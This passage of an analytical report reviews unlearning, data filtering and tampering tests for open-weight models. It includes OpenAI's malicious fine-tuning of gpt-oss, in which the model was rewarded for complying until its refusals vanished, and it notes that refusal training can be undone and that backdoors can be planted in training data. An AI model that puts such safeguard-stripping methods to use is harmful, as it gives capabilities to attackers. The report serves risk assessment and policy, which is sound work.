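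| Well-funded group using the same API | Deletion, if the group can't get the help elsewhere | Jailbreaks and multi-step questions put to a model without filters or refusals | Partly, with strict data filtering |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | Suppression that survives fine-tuning | Testers train copies through the real service, with examples chosen to defeat the safeguard | Not shown |
| Someone who has the weights but no hazardous training data | Deletion | Retraining on some facts and testing on others, at several learning rates | Strict filtering mostly passes, and most unlearning fails |
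| Someone who has the weights and the relevant papers | Deletion and costly relearning | The best attack that testers can find within a stated budget for data, computing and skill | No |
| Someone who gives an open-weight model the relevant papers to read | Resistance to supplied documents, which removal doesn't provide | An open-book test after fine-tuning | No |
| Someone seeking a private fact from a closed model | Suppression, or deletion if the law requires it | Repeated extraction attempts with varied prompts | Unreliably |
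| Someone seeking a private fact from open weights | Deletion | Checking whether the model still ranks the true answer above plausible alternatives, before and after retraining on similar facts | Only retraining without any copy of the fact does so reliably |

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* instead matches the strength of removal to the kind of information. It treats suppression as enough for copyrighted text, but requires weakening the model's internal representations for personal data. It requires true forgetting for hazardous knowledge and for backdoors, which are harmful responses that an attacker has planted in the training data. True forgetting here means the retraining standard, which none of the reviewed methods meets.

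Choosing the strength of removal by the type of information alone sets the standard too high in some cases and too low in others. Good suppression may be enough for hazardous knowledge in a closed model, while a private address in an open-weight model needs full deletion. Even full deletion isn't enough against someone who retrains an open-weight model on published papers.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

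OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b against a strong attacker before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed that the attacker had machine-learning expertise, could collect specialist data and could spend over a million dollars on computing, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They played this attacker, using OpenAI's training technology.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without noticeably reducing its general ability. The specialist training that followed included 264 practice cybersecurity challenges and questions about errors in laboratory protocols.

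OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the two questions the company needed to answer with its tests. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to OpenAI's "High" capability level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The second was whether a release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. These questions fit the cheapest-route rule fairly well, since they cover what an attacker could get by retraining this model and what they could already get elsewhere.

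In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of tacit knowledge but lower on OpenAI's other tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High level. On four outside tests by SecureBio, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 overall and scored roughly three to five points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The fine-tuned model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols.

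On most biology tests, another open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the malicious fine-tuning. The exception was a set of troubleshooting questions based on protocols that experts had used but that were not available online. Both the original and the fine-tuned gpt-oss did significantly better on these than the other open models. These questions test practical knowledge that a novice lacks, so the result deserves extra weight. However, Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the competing models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already get from them.

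The cybersecurity training achieved little. The original model had never refused the test tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove, and the web browser helped in only 4% of attempts. Most failures came from poor general skills, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. These results fit the earlier distinction between facts and skills.

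OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field, and the results contributed to the decision to release it. The conclusion applied to the attacks and competing models of 2025. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The exercises differ, so the scores can't be compared directly, but they suggest that such an assessment can go out of date quickly.

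### What the study found about filtering

OpenAI filtered hazardous material, particularly on biological threats, out of gpt-oss's pretraining data, using filters it had built for GPT-4o. It also cut the text from several biology datasets by about half. To test whether the cut mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that did about as well on general tests but whose training data had not been cut in the same way. They trained both models not to refuse and found similar performance in biology, which suggests that the cut had no substantial effect.

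This is weak evidence against filtering in general. A fact that appears in many documents will usually survive halving the dataset. *Deep Ignorance* instead tried to remove every relevant document. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in other ways that affected their knowledge of biology.

Wallace and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that attackers may not quickly gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text, but they didn't test this. They say that adding the filtered documents back might improve the model further, as might larger training sets and better tools. Their "worst case" therefore leaves out large-scale relearning, which is the attack that matters most for a filtered open-weight model.

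They also warn against relying only on comparisons with models that are already available. Suppose each new release is two points better than the last on some dangerous task. Each developer can say its model adds little, yet after ten releases the best model available to attackers is 20 points better. Developers therefore need a fixed limit as well as a comparison.

### What later open releases disclose

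Few developers of open-weight models report this kind of work. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. The documentation for six mentioned curating data for safety, in some cases only in a few sentences or only for later stages of training. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, and only gpt-oss was released with a test of malicious fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues note that developers may do more than they report.

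Meta discloses little more about Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model released in August 2026. Its model card, which Unsloth reposted as *Muse Glimmer 30B*, describes safety training by example and by reinforcement learning. The card doesn't mention pretraining data filtering or adversarial fine-tuning, but it refers readers to a fuller report on Muse Spark, the larger model from which Meta distilled Glimmer. Meta lists training data filtering among its protections for Muse Spark.

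Whatever Meta filtered, it evidently left in much of the biology that WMDP tests. Glimmer scored 86.5% on the WMDP biology questions, close to Kimi K3's 89.1%. Guessing from the answer options doesn't explain a score this high.

Meta judged that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats, mainly because larger open-weight models are more capable. This comparison isn't quite fair under the cheapest-route rule. Kimi K3 beats Glimmer on all six chemistry and biology tests in the card, but it needs far more expensive hardware, while Glimmer runs on a home computer. Google's Gemma 4 is a better comparison because it is about the same size as Glimmer, it scored higher on four of the six tests, and people have already stripped its safeguards. Meta's conclusion seems reasonable for these tests, but it depends on Google having released a similar model first.

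*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not cover training-data filtering or resistance to fine-tuning. The model attempted cyberattacks with its safeguards intact, so an attacker who wants that kind of help may not need to tamper with it. The assessment tested the model's behavior and not its training data, so only the developer, Moonshot, can disclose what it filtered. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published a technical report along with the weights.

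The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* records that Mistral provided no information on the data used to pretrain or fine-tune that model, which was released in December 2025. It is unclear whether Mistral has disclosed filtering or tampering tests for Mistral Large 4.

Even a detailed disclosure is hard to check. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that could let a developer prove that it excluded certain data without revealing the rest of its training data. But such a proof would currently take far too much computing for a model with billions of weights and trillions of training tokens. For now, outsiders can test the finished model or trust the developer's account.

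### What rules and standards require

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to the approach set out here. It is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Developers who sign it commit to mitigations that withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, and that take account of how they release the model.

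The code lists training-data filtering, input and output filters, and refusal training as examples of mitigations, without separating those that remove information from those that hide it. But the robustness requirement should lead to some of the same conclusions. Refusal training might meet it for a closed model with good monitoring, but would be hard to defend as the main protection for an open-weight model, since people can undo the training in minutes.

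The code also covers the third route, since its commitment to secure a model's weights doesn't apply if a more capable model is already available for download. This exemption makes sense if a thief wants only general capability, but less sense if the thief wants private information, such as a person's address, because the more capable model won't contain it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a second draft of its voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in January 2025. Under the draft, developers would anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure that risk, manage it before deployment and protect the weights from theft. These objectives concern the resulting risk, so a developer could meet them by suppressing the sensitive information, removing it or not releasing the model.

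The UK's AI Security Institute takes a similar view in its *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025). A developer first states which outcomes its safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must withstand. It then gathers evidence that the safeguards meet these requirements and plans to repeat the assessment after deployment. This procedure would work well with the table above, but the developer still has to recognize that safeguards against an attacker who has the weights need a different test from safeguards against one who has only chat access.

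California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they secure unreleased weights. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Both laws mainly require disclosure, and neither sets a minimum cost for retraining a model on hazardous material.

None of these rules and standards appears to explicitly distinguish suppression from deletion. European data protection law comes closest, because regulators may have to decide whether someone could extract personal data from the weights. For hazardous knowledge, a developer could accurately describe its refusal training under the California law and then release a model whose refusals anyone can remove.
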